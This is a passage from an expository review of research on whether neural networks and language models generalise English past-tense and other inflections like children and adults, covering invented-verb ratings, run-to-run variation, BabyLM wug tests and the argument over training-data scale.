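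The claim is wrong for the transducers and for Bullinaria's network. The better transducer generalised from 100 verbs of the sort that children hear, and Bullinaria's network passed 90 per cent at about 190 verbs when all were regular and about 600 when a tenth were irregular. These networks produce forms like *snew* more readily than children do, and training them on more verbs has so far done little to change that.

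## Whether networks inflect invented verbs as people do

A network trained on a hundred verbs can add -ed to most new ones and still generalise differently from people. Tests on real verbs don't show this difference well, because most real verbs have only one correct past tense. People disagree about invented verbs, which have no correct past tense. Given *spling*, some say *splinged* and others *splung*, so researchers can check whether a network's answers vary in the same way.

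### Albright and Hayes's invented verbs

Most of these comparisons use answers that Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, collected for 58 invented verbs. The verbs sound like ordinary English words, unlike Prasada and Pinker's *ploamph*. Their earlier paper, *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, also describes the two experiments. In the first, people were given a sentence such as "The chance to rife would be very exciting" and supplied the verb's past tense in the next sentence. They usually said *rifed* and occasionally *rofe*. In the second, people supplied a past tense and then rated two or three possible forms from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). For *scride*, the choices were *scrided*, *scrode* and *scrid*.

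Albright and Hayes chose 41 of the verbs using their rule-learning program, which Kirov and Cotterell later compared with their network. The program starts with a separate rule for each real verb, such as "add t to *miss*". It then compares rules that make the same change and keeps what their verbs have in common. From *miss* and *press*, for example, it gets a rule that adds t after an s that follows a certain kind of vowel. Further comparisons lead to broader rules, up to one that adds -ed to any verb.

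The program keeps both the narrow and the broad rules and gives each a confidence score. A rule that works for 990 verbs out of 1,000 deserves more trust than one that works for 5 out of 5, so the score depends on the amount of evidence:

confidence = p − z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of verbs the rule could apply to, and p is the share it gets right, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly 0 or 1. The setting z determines how much the program marks down rules with little evidence. If z is 1.15, a rule that works for 5 out of 5 verbs scores 0.77, and one that works for 990 out of 1,000 scores 0.99. Each past-tense form gets the score of the highest-scoring rule that produces it.

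Some regular past tenses therefore score higher than others. Every English verb that ends in a voiceless "hissing" sound, such as f, s or sh, is regular, so the program has a very reliable rule for *blafe*. Albright and Hayes call such a group of verbs an island of reliability. There are islands for irregular patterns too, and the invented verbs cover all four combinations:

| | No irregular island | Irregular island |
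| --- | --- | --- |
| **Regular island** | blafe | bize (*boze*) |
| **No regular island** | gude | spling (*splung*) |

People preferred the regular form for nearly every verb, but they rated regular forms from an island, such as *blafed*, higher than those from outside one, such as *guded*. Across the 41 verbs, the program's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 for regular forms and 0.57 for irregular ones.

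### Why neither one rule nor analogy explains the ratings

If speakers have a single rule that adds -ed to any verb, *blafed* and *guded* should sound equally good. But some regular forms sound worse than others. Some compete with a good irregular form, as *splinged* does with *splung*, but Albright and Hayes found that this competition doesn't explain the whole effect. Pinker and Ullman reply that people also remember some regular past tenses. That may be right, but then the rule alone doesn't explain how people judge regular verbs.

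Albright and Hayes tested the opposite idea with a model that has no rules and rates a past tense only by how closely the invented verb resembles real ones. It had trouble with patterns that depend on an abstract feature of a word. For instance, *miss*, *laugh* and *push* all end in a voiceless hissing sound, though they don't sound much alike. The model also favoured implausible forms because of a single similar verb, as if someone gave *shee* the past tense *shaw* because of *see* and *saw*.

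The rule-learning program avoids both problems. It can also inflect *ploamph*. It adds a t sound to *out-Bach*, even though no English verb in its training list ends in the same sound as *Bach*, because it represents the features which that sound shares with f and k.

These results count against the particular analogical model that Albright and Hayes built. They also tried Skousen's analogical model and couldn't find settings that fitted their data well, but someone else might. The results don't rule out the association view, because a network that has learned hundreds of regular verbs ending in hissing sounds should be especially likely to add -ed to *blafe*.

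### One run or many

In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell tested their network on the same invented verbs. The correlation between the network's probabilities and how often people produced each form was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. These correlations were slightly higher than the rule-learning program's, and they seemed to show that the network generalised as people do.

These are rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists. A value of 1 means that ranking the forms by the network's probabilities gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how often people said them. Researchers calculate the correlations separately for regular and irregular forms, because otherwise a program that scored every regular form 1 and every irregular form 0 would appear to match people well.

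Kirov and Cotterell's figures came from a single trained network. *Are we there yet?* reports on 20 networks of the same design that started from different random weights, half of them trained on a slightly longer list of verbs. All learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people's answers on the invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's 2018 correlations are near the top of the first range and above the second. They kept some verbs out of training, so the comparison isn't exact, but they had probably trained an unusually good network by luck.

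Part of this variation comes from the measure. For most invented verbs, a network gives one form a probability of over 98 per cent. In one case, *nolded* got 98.7 per cent and *nelt* 1.2. If another network gives *nolded* 99.1 per cent, it may rank many places higher among the 58 regular forms, although the difference hardly matters.

The researchers therefore also looked at how each network ranked the possible past tenses of the same verb. They counted how often a network's five most probable forms included all those that Albright and Hayes had suggested. This varied too, from 29 to 47 per cent of the verbs. The networks mostly agreed on the best form but rarely on the second best.

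Such disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, since people also disagree. The human figures combine the answers of many speakers, so if each network represents one speaker, a group of networks should be compared with a group of people. The researchers trained 50 more networks and drew 100 answers per verb from each. The combined answers correlated with the human figures at 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones.

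The networks' combined answers were mostly plausible and included fewer unexpected forms than people's answers did. But the networks consistently preferred an irregular form for four of the verbs, while people did so only for *chind*. People most often left *chind* unchanged, whereas the networks preferred *chound*.

Treating each run as a speaker is reasonable, but the likeness is limited. Fifty networks that differ only in their starting weights have all learned from the same list of verbs, whereas people know different verbs and may speak different dialects. The 2018 result is weak evidence whether a network represents the average speaker or a single one. If it represents the average speaker, we should look at a typical run, which has a correlation of about 0.3. If it represents a single speaker, we wouldn't expect it to match a group's average, and we can learn little about the design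 from one good match.

Training the networks for less time made them more like people on the invented verbs. After ten epochs, the average correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, higher than at any later point the researchers checked. But at that stage the networks still got most real irregular verbs wrong, so they can't be good models of adults.

### Other designs

Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, tested whether other designs do better. They trained a transformer and four recurrent networks, one of which used Kirov and Cotterell's design, and averaged the probabilities from ten runs of each. The table gives the rank correlations of these averages with how often people produced each form and with how highly they rated it.

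| Model | Produced, regular | Produced, irregular | Rated, regular | Rated, irregular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-learning program (*Are we there yet?*) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Rule-learning program (Wiemerslage and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Kirov and Cotterell's network, single run | 0.48 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Same design, average of 10 runs (*Are we there yet?*) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
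| Same design, 50 runs combined (*Are we there yet?*) | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Same design, 10 runs (Wiemerslage and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Transformer, 10 runs (Wiemerslage and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the same study, the transformer matched people better than the rule-learning program did on all four measures. The program did better than all four recurrent networks on the ratings, but all four did better than the program on the irregular forms people produced. Wiemerslage and colleagues' statement that the program beat all the recurrent networks therefore does not hold for every measure.

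Small differences in this table don't mean much. With only 58 verbs, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.66. Comparisons between two models on the same verbs can be more precise, but a gap of 0.05 or 0.1 is still weak evidence of a real difference.

The networks that were best at real verbs weren't consistently the most like people. When Wiemerslage and colleagues removed attention from Kirov and Cotterell's design, its accuracy on new regular verbs fell from 97 to 83 per cent, but its correlation with the irregular forms people produced rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Across all their models and tests, which included German plurals, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and resemblance to people.

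### What the mix of training verbs changes

*How do we get there?* examines the training list instead of the network's design. Its transformers learned from lists based on the same 3,959 verbs. One list included each verb once, another included each verb as many times as its CELEX frequency count, and a third repeated only the irregular verbs. The researchers also trained transformers on 129 irregular verbs and a new sample of only 283, 129 or 48 regular verbs each epoch.

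The table shows the results for the plain transformer. The last two columns use ordinary correlations, which reflect the size of differences as well as their order, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations above.

| Training list | Irregular share | New regular verbs right | New irregular verbs right | Correlation, regular forms produced | Correlation, irregular forms produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
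| Each verb once | 3.4% | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Each verb by frequency | 31.3% | 98.0% | 11.0% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Only irregular verbs by frequency | 92.3% | 95.7% | 22.0% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 283 regular, 129 irregular | 31.3% | 77.0% | 21.0% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 129 regular, 129 irregular | 50.0% | 72.7% | 23.0% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 48 regular, 129 irregular | 72.6% | 58.7% | 32.0% | 0.61 | 0.46 |

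Repeating irregular verbs hardly affected the transformers' accuracy on new regular verbs, even when irregular verbs made up 92 per cent of the list. Accuracy fell a great deal when each epoch included fewer different regular verbs. *How do we get there?* takes this as a sign that the transformers had some abstract grasp of which verbs are regular. But the association view also predicts that -ed will spread to new verbs more easily when more different verbs take it, so the result doesn't favour rules over graded connections.

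Most errors on new irregular verbs were overregularisations. Some transformers had to label a verb as regular or irregular before inflecting it. When the researchers supplied the correct label, the accuracy of one of these transformers on new irregular verbs rose from 10 to 54 per cent. It had often learned a suitable irregular pattern but labelled the verb as regular.

The transformers trained on fewer regular verbs were the most like people in their use of regular forms, although they got between 23 and 41 per cent of new regular verbs wrong. A network trained almost entirely on regular verbs is probably less like people because it is nearly certain of -ed every time, which leaves little variation to compare with theirs. By the same measure, the rule-learning program in *Are we there yet?* had correlations of 0.62 for regular forms and 0.14 for irregular ones. The transformer trained on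 equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs matched it on regular forms and did better on irregular ones.

Even this transformer gave only regular answers for 36 of the 58 verbs, while people produced at least one irregular form for every verb except *nace*. The researchers collected just 25 answers per verb from the transformer, so they could easily have missed some rare forms. Still, *How do we get there?* concludes that transformers favor one kind of past tense too strongly and are poor models of how people inflect verbs.

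### Errors no speaker would make

A network can also give an answer that follows no pattern in the language, as the 1986 network did with *membled* for *mail*. *Weird Inflects but OK* (Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) looked for such "silly" errors in the output of the two best systems from a 2017 contest. Both were neural networks trained on 10,000 word forms in each language. The researchers sorted by hand the networks' errors on 1,000 test words in each of twelve languages.

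They classed only 96 of the 1,701 errors as silly. One system cut off the end of a long German word for "pesticide", for example, and the other produced *atuengáis* as a form of the Spanish verb *atener*, although no Spanish verb changes its stem in that way. In most errors, the system applied a real pattern to the wrong word, such as *pront* for the Dutch *printte* ("printed").

English was the only one of the twelve languages with no silly errors. The two systems made 60 errors in English between them: 36 were misapplied patterns, 18 were spelling mistakes and 6 came from faults in the answer key. Bizarre forms are therefore a minor problem in English when networks have enough training data. The more important difference from people is how often networks use irregular patterns that exist in English.

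### An irregular pattern in Spanish

About 7 per cent of Spanish verbs have a special stem in the "I" form of the present tense and throughout the present subjunctive. *Salir* ("to leave"), for example, has *salgo* ("I leave") and the subjunctive *salgas*, but *sales* for "you leave". In an experiment by Nevins and colleagues, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, such as *llutes* ("you") and *lluso* ("I"), and had to supply a third. Someone who follows the irregular pattern would give *llusas* as the "you" form of the subjunctive, and someone who keeps the stem of *llutes* would give *llutas*. Speakers used the irregular stem in only about 33 per cent of their answers.

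*Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* gave the same task to transformers trained on lists with 10, 50 or 90 per cent irregular verbs. The transformers used the irregular stem in 43 to 49 per cent of their answers. When the regular and irregular stems differed, people typically preferred the regular one by almost two to one. The transformers trained on 10 or 50 per cent irregular verbs used both about equally, and those trained on 90 per cent used the irregular stem more often, by about four to three.

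The researchers conclude that a network can learn this pattern from examples alone. The percentages aren't strong evidence for that, because a network choosing between the two stems at random would also use each about half the time. Better evidence is that a verb's similarity to real irregular verbs affected the transformers' answers when 10 or 50 per cent of their training verbs were irregular. It had no such effect on people. The other recent study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, reaches the conclusion in its title.

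People's answers may also depend on the task. In a similar Italian experiment, speakers chose between two forms instead of producing one, and about 60 per cent of them preferred the irregular stem. A network that seems to overuse an irregular pattern in one test might therefore match people more closely in another.

### What adult ratings can show about children

Adults' answers are evidence of what children eventually learn. If adults judge *blafed* better than *guded*, a theory of learning has to explain how they came to prefer it. A theory in which children discover one rule and learn nothing more about regular verbs could not explain this preference.

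But testing adults can't show how many verbs a child needs before adding -ed to new ones, or in what order the child learns the patterns. Networks that learn from 4,000 verbs have a vocabulary many times larger than a three-year-old's. Children and adults can also give different answers, as they did with Berko's *gling*, so a network that matches adults may still be a poor model of children.

Adult ratings can also reflect attitudes that young children are unlikely to have. People gave surprisingly high ratings to forms like *prant* for the invented verb *pran*. Albright and Hayes suspect this is because Americans know real past tenses of this kind, such as *burnt*, mostly from books and may find them prestigious.

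Islands of reliability might matter more to children than to adults. Just before her first recorded error, Sarah knew an estimated 124 regular verbs and 69 irregular ones. Suppose nine of the regular verbs ended in sounds like f or sh. With z at 1.15, Albright and Hayes's formula gives a confidence of 0.87 for the rule that covers those nine and only 0.60 for a rule that adds -ed to every verb. The difference is much smaller with the 4,253 verbs used to train the program, which give over 0.99 and about 0.94. If children learn as the program does, they should prefer *blafed* to *guded* more strongly than adults do. To find out, researchers would have to test young children on these verbs and compare them with networks trained on a vocabulary of the same size.

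## Language models that learn from running text

A child learning the past tense has to pick out past-tense forms from sentences like "we walked to the park and then you fell over" and match each one to its verb. Researchers who train a network on pairs like *walk* and *walked* have already done this work for it. Language models learn by predicting text, so their task is more like the child's.

A GPT-style model goes through a text from left to right and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Suppose that after "yesterday we" it gives *walk* a probability of 3 per cent and *walked* 2 per cent, and the text continues with *walked*. Training then adjusts the weights so that *walked* becomes more probable after words like these. The text has no grammatical labels, so the model has to learn that *walked* is a past tense, and that it belongs with *walk*, from how people use the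 two words.

Researchers measure the training data for these models in words of running text instead of lemmas, because every word is a training example and they choose texts rather than individual verbs. Yang found 1,022 different past-tense verbs in five million words of speech to children, so training data of that kind and size would contain roughly a thousand. A transformer trained on about that many pairs of English verbs and their past tenses makes few errors.

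### How splitting words can hide -ed

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, which the model then predicts one at a time. Most tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones. If *walked* is a single piece, the model starts with unrelated lists of numbers for *walk* and *walked*, just as it does for *go* and *went*, and nothing in its input shows that *walked* and *jumped* share an ending. If the tokenizer splits off the *ed*, the same piece appears after hundreds of verbs. If every letter is a separate piece, the input shows the ending, but the model has to learn where the verb stops and the ending begins.

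The tokenizer can therefore solve part of the problem in advance. In *Simulating children's verb inflection errors in English using an LSTM language model*, Freudenthal, Pine and Bannard (2023) split verbs into stems and endings before training a model on speech to children. The model made a common childhood error, using a bare verb where English needs -s ("he go"), and avoided the reverse error, which children seldom make. This matches children's errors well, but children have to find the endings themselves. The models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) learn during training where to cut words, and some of the pieces they find in CHILDES transcripts correspond to real stems and endings.

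### Five million words of speech to children

Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, tested whether language models go through children's three stages of correct use, errors and recovery. They trained their models on about five million words of American speech to children, on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia, or on both. Two models were small versions of GPT, with 11 and 30 million weights. The third was BabyBERTa, which has 8.5 million weights and learns by filling in hidden pieces of a sentence from the words on both sides. They ran each model through its data ten times and averaged the results of five runs with different random starting weights.

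The test had 1,000 sets of three sentences, such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article". The sentence with the highest probability counted as the model's preference. At each point in training, Haga and colleagues tested only verbs whose plain and past forms had both already appeared in the training data, which a test for a U-shape requires.

Averaged over all verbs, no model followed the same course as the children. The GPT-style models that worked with letters showed an early dip in accuracy, but before the dip most of them had chosen the correct form no more than half the time. By the end they still chose it only about half the time. BabyBERTa chose an overregularised form more than 80 per cent of the time, except early in training. The ordinary tokenizer had kept most past tenses whole, so the researchers made another that splits off the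 ending. This raised the final score only to around 60 per cent.

The results also varied by type of verb. The table shows the letter-based GPT-style model trained on speech to children.

| Type of verb | Preference at the end of training |
| --- | --- |
| *hurt*, *shut*, *upset* | Correct form, as throughout training |
| *bring*, *buy*, *catch*, *have*, *make*, *teach* | Increasingly the correct form, with large swings |
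| *bend*, *build*, *spend* | Overregularised form, about 90 per cent of the time |
| Four other types, with verbs such as *keep*, *ride*, *sing* and *speak* | Overregularised form more often than not |

The second group came closest to a U-shape. The model preferred forms like *maked* for the first 1,000 training steps, correct forms for the next 1,000, and forms like *maked* again until about step 4,000, when it gradually began to recover. The curve was clearest for *have* and *make*. Haga and colleagues consider this more child-like than the switching in Kirov and Cotterell's network, because the dip lasted longer and affected a whole group of verbs.

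That seems too generous. The group has only six verbs, and with eight groups' curves all unstable, one may resemble a U by chance. The dip also came during the first 6,000 of 12,000 training steps, while the training procedure was still increasing the size of its adjustments, so the training schedule may have caused part of it.

The models went on preferring forms like *writed*, even though overregularised forms made up only 0.49 per cent of the past tenses in the speech they learned from. Haga and colleagues suggest that this is because many test sentences lack a time word like *yesterday*, so a model may favour whichever form looks most like the common plain verb. This would explain why *hurt* was easy, since its past tense is the same as the plain verb. They also found that the models did better when the past tense differs from the verb by only a letter or two, as *made* does from *make*.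 But verbs like *bend* had the worst results, although *bent* is just as close to *bend*.

Another possibility is that a language model doesn't treat *wrote* as evidence against *writed*. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) studied a similar problem, with sentences like "Tom laughed me", in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. They used models trained on 26 million words from CHILDES. Some linguists think that children learn to avoid this mistake by hearing "made me laugh" instead, much as *wrote* is supposed to block *writed*. If the models learned this way, removing sentences like "made me laugh" for a particular verb from the training data should have made the mistake more probable than removing other uses of the verb did, but it made the mistake less probable. The researchers stripped the endings from all verbs in their main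 experiments, so the result doesn't apply directly to the past tense, but it suggests that blocking may not come automatically from predicting text.

The GPT-style models resembled children in some respects. They preferred *writed* to *wroted*, although Kuczaj's older children shifted towards *wroted* and the models did not. The letter-based model trained on speech to children also did better on verbs that were frequent in its data, with a correlation of 0.42. Haga and colleagues don't consider this strong, but it is about as strong as the link between Abe's errors and how often his parents used each verb. BabyBERTa resembled children less. It generally preferred *wroted*, and when trained on the same speech it did somewhat worse on frequent verbs, with a correlation of −0.29.

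### Preferring a form and saying it

A preference test can't measure how often a speaker would make an error. Suppose a model gives *went* a probability of 60 per cent and *goed* 40 per cent in every sentence. It would get a perfect score, but if we sampled its output from those probabilities, it would overregularise far more than Abe did. Adam, whose error rate peaked at 6 per cent in his worst month, would probably have preferred the correct form of most verbs throughout on such a test, and his U-shape might not have shown up at all. The lack of a U-shape in these models is therefore weak evidence that they differ from children. Their lasting preference for forms like *writed* is much better evidence, because children usually say the correct form.

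Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) make a more general objection in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*. Young children can't reliably judge sentences, so there are no children's judgements to compare with a model's. Even the wug test works reliably only from about the first grade, although children learn the plural rule by the age of two. Researchers therefore usually measure children's progress by what the children say.

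Vázquez Martínez and Yang therefore compared how models and children use *the* and *a*, drawing on recordings of twelve children's speech. At each place where a child had said either word before a noun, a model received the conversation up to that point and assigned each word a probability. The children passed both of the study's tests: they combined the two words freely with different nouns, and they chose between them appropriately for the conversation. Of the 45 models, none trained on a comparable amount of text passed both tests, but two trained on very large amounts did.

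The same method would suit the past tense. Researchers could take every place where Adam said *went* or *goed* and add up the probability a model gives to *goed*, which would produce an error rate they could compare directly with his.

### Past tenses in the BabyLM contest

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to build good language models from limited text. One category allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, normally with no more than ten passes through the data (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The larger English collection provided includes 28.4 million words of speech to children, along with film subtitles, children's stories and other texts.

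The BabyLM organisers added a past-tense wug test in 2025 and kept it hidden until two weeks before the deadline so that teams couldn't design their models around it (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Its items come from *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023). For that study, researchers changed one or two letters in each of 50 irregular verbs and asked 28 volunteers for the past tenses of the made-up verbs. For *veed*, the answers included *veeded*, *ved* and *vode*. A model's score is the correlation between the probabilities it gives these forms and people's preferences.

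Some published scores are very poor. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports on seven versions of a model trained on conversations between children and caregivers. None matched people's preferences even slightly, with correlations ranging from −0.19 to −0.01.

Charpentier and colleagues found that models' scores on this test didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. They suggest that the models may have moved from memorising or overgeneralising to true generalisation. The late rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models learn too slowly, even though a three-year-old has heard at most about 30 million words. The training count includes repeated passes through the same text. The test also measures agreement with adults on verbs that resemble irregular ones, so a model could prefer -ed for most new verbs well before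 its score rose.

The way a model trains also seems to matter. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) gave its models more practice on pieces that were hard to predict, and Charpentier and colleagues credit it with better results on the wug tests. The same paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the contest's overall scores, since one of its models scored higher than the properly trained ones even though a mistake had made its training go wrong.

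These remain the latest scores from the contest, since the 2026 evaluation doesn't include a wug test.

### Large models and invented words

One can ask a large language model for the past tense of *veed*. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* did this with ChatGPT-3.5, which did worse than both the best human volunteer and the strongest specialised programs. That model is several generations old, so its results show little about current ones. More recent studies have mostly addressed other questions. For example, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests large models on a version of English in which every main verb is an invented word. The verbs already have English endings, so the model doesn't have to supply -ed.

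In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave six models a wug test on plurals in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models were about as accurate as people, and did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. The researchers conclude that the amount of training text matters more than the complexity of a language's grammar.

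The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Of the four languages, English and Spanish have the most speakers and, by the study's measure, the simplest grammars, so both explanations predict that models will do best in them. The explanations differ only on whether Greek or Catalan should come last. The researchers also used the number of speakers to estimate the amount of text, although they note that Catalan has an unusually strong presence online. The English items, such as *mucumber* and *rospital*, are real words with the first consonant changed, so a model could get *rospitals* right by copying *hospitals*.

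*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can apply a pattern to something new. Kim and Lee studied the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the next word's first sound, much as the pronunciation of -ed depends on the verb's last sound. This choice is a better test for a model that learns from text, because *a* and *an* are spelled differently, while -ed is nearly always spelled the same.

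Kim and Lee examined the lists of numbers that represent words in three models. In each model, they looked for a combination of these numbers, called a direction, that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words. They found the direction using about 9,000 words whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*, then tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. It classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, so it depended on more than the first letter.

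They then made 500 artificial words for each model, which were only lists of numbers with no spelling at all. They removed whatever each list had of the vowel direction and added back a chosen amount:

new word = list without the direction + α × direction

As α increased, the models switched from *a* to *an* before the same artificial word. They can't have memorised the answer, because the artificial words had never appeared in their training. The method also worked in four other languages. In Turkish, it worked for an ending that depends on the vowel before it, which is more like -ed than *a* and *an* are.

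When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an artificial word began with a vowel sound, changing α had only a weak and inconsistent effect. The models could use the sound pattern without being able to report it, just as a three-year-old can say *walked* without knowing what a voiceless consonant is. Kim and Lee don't claim that the models contain a rule. A single graded quantity controls the choice, which fits the association view, but that quantity applies to new items as generally as a rule would.

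### The argument over scale

In his 2023 paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi argued that language models should count as theories of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless inborn knowledge narrowed the possibilities. Piantadosi answered that language models succeed with a design that is "relatively unconstrained". To the objection that they need too much text, he replied that methods for training them on very small amounts would inevitably improve.

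In their reply, Kodner and colleagues point out that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 10,000 times the roughly 30 million words that a three-year-old may have heard. Payne later put the model's input at 570 billion words and the ratio at 5,000, which implies that a three-year-old has heard about 114 million words. The gap has since grown, as many current models train on trillions of words.

Kodner and colleagues also deny that the models are unconstrained. They cite an experiment in which several kinds of network learned from the same few examples. The examples fitted two patterns, and some kinds of network learned one and some the other, so each design must have favoured certain patterns from the start. They argue that if a network one day learns from as little data as a child does, its built-in preferences will be part of the reason, which is close to what Chomsky claimed. Their other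 main objection is that a theory has to explain how people learn language, and a model that only predicts text doesn't do that.

The argument about scale holds for models like GPT-3, because their success with invented words can't show that a child could learn the same pattern from 30 million words. That success also isn't evidence that the models needed 300 billion words to learn -ed. Researchers have to train models on less text to find out how much is needed, and Kodner and colleagues doubted in 2023 that the field would put much effort into this.

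The BabyLM contest has now run for four years, and its results partly support each side. Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences about as well as a model with 70 billion weights, the kind of progress Piantadosi expected. Kodner and colleagues consider such tests weak, because a model can often exploit accidental differences between the sentences. Models with child-sized input still do worse than children at using *the* and *a* in conversation and at choosing past tenses, the two tasks closest to what children do.

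Word counts also leave out much of what a child learns from. A child who hears "you dropped it" can usually see the cup on the floor, which helps show that -ed refers to the past. A text-only model has only the surrounding words. But written text marks where each word begins and ends, which a child has to work out from sound.
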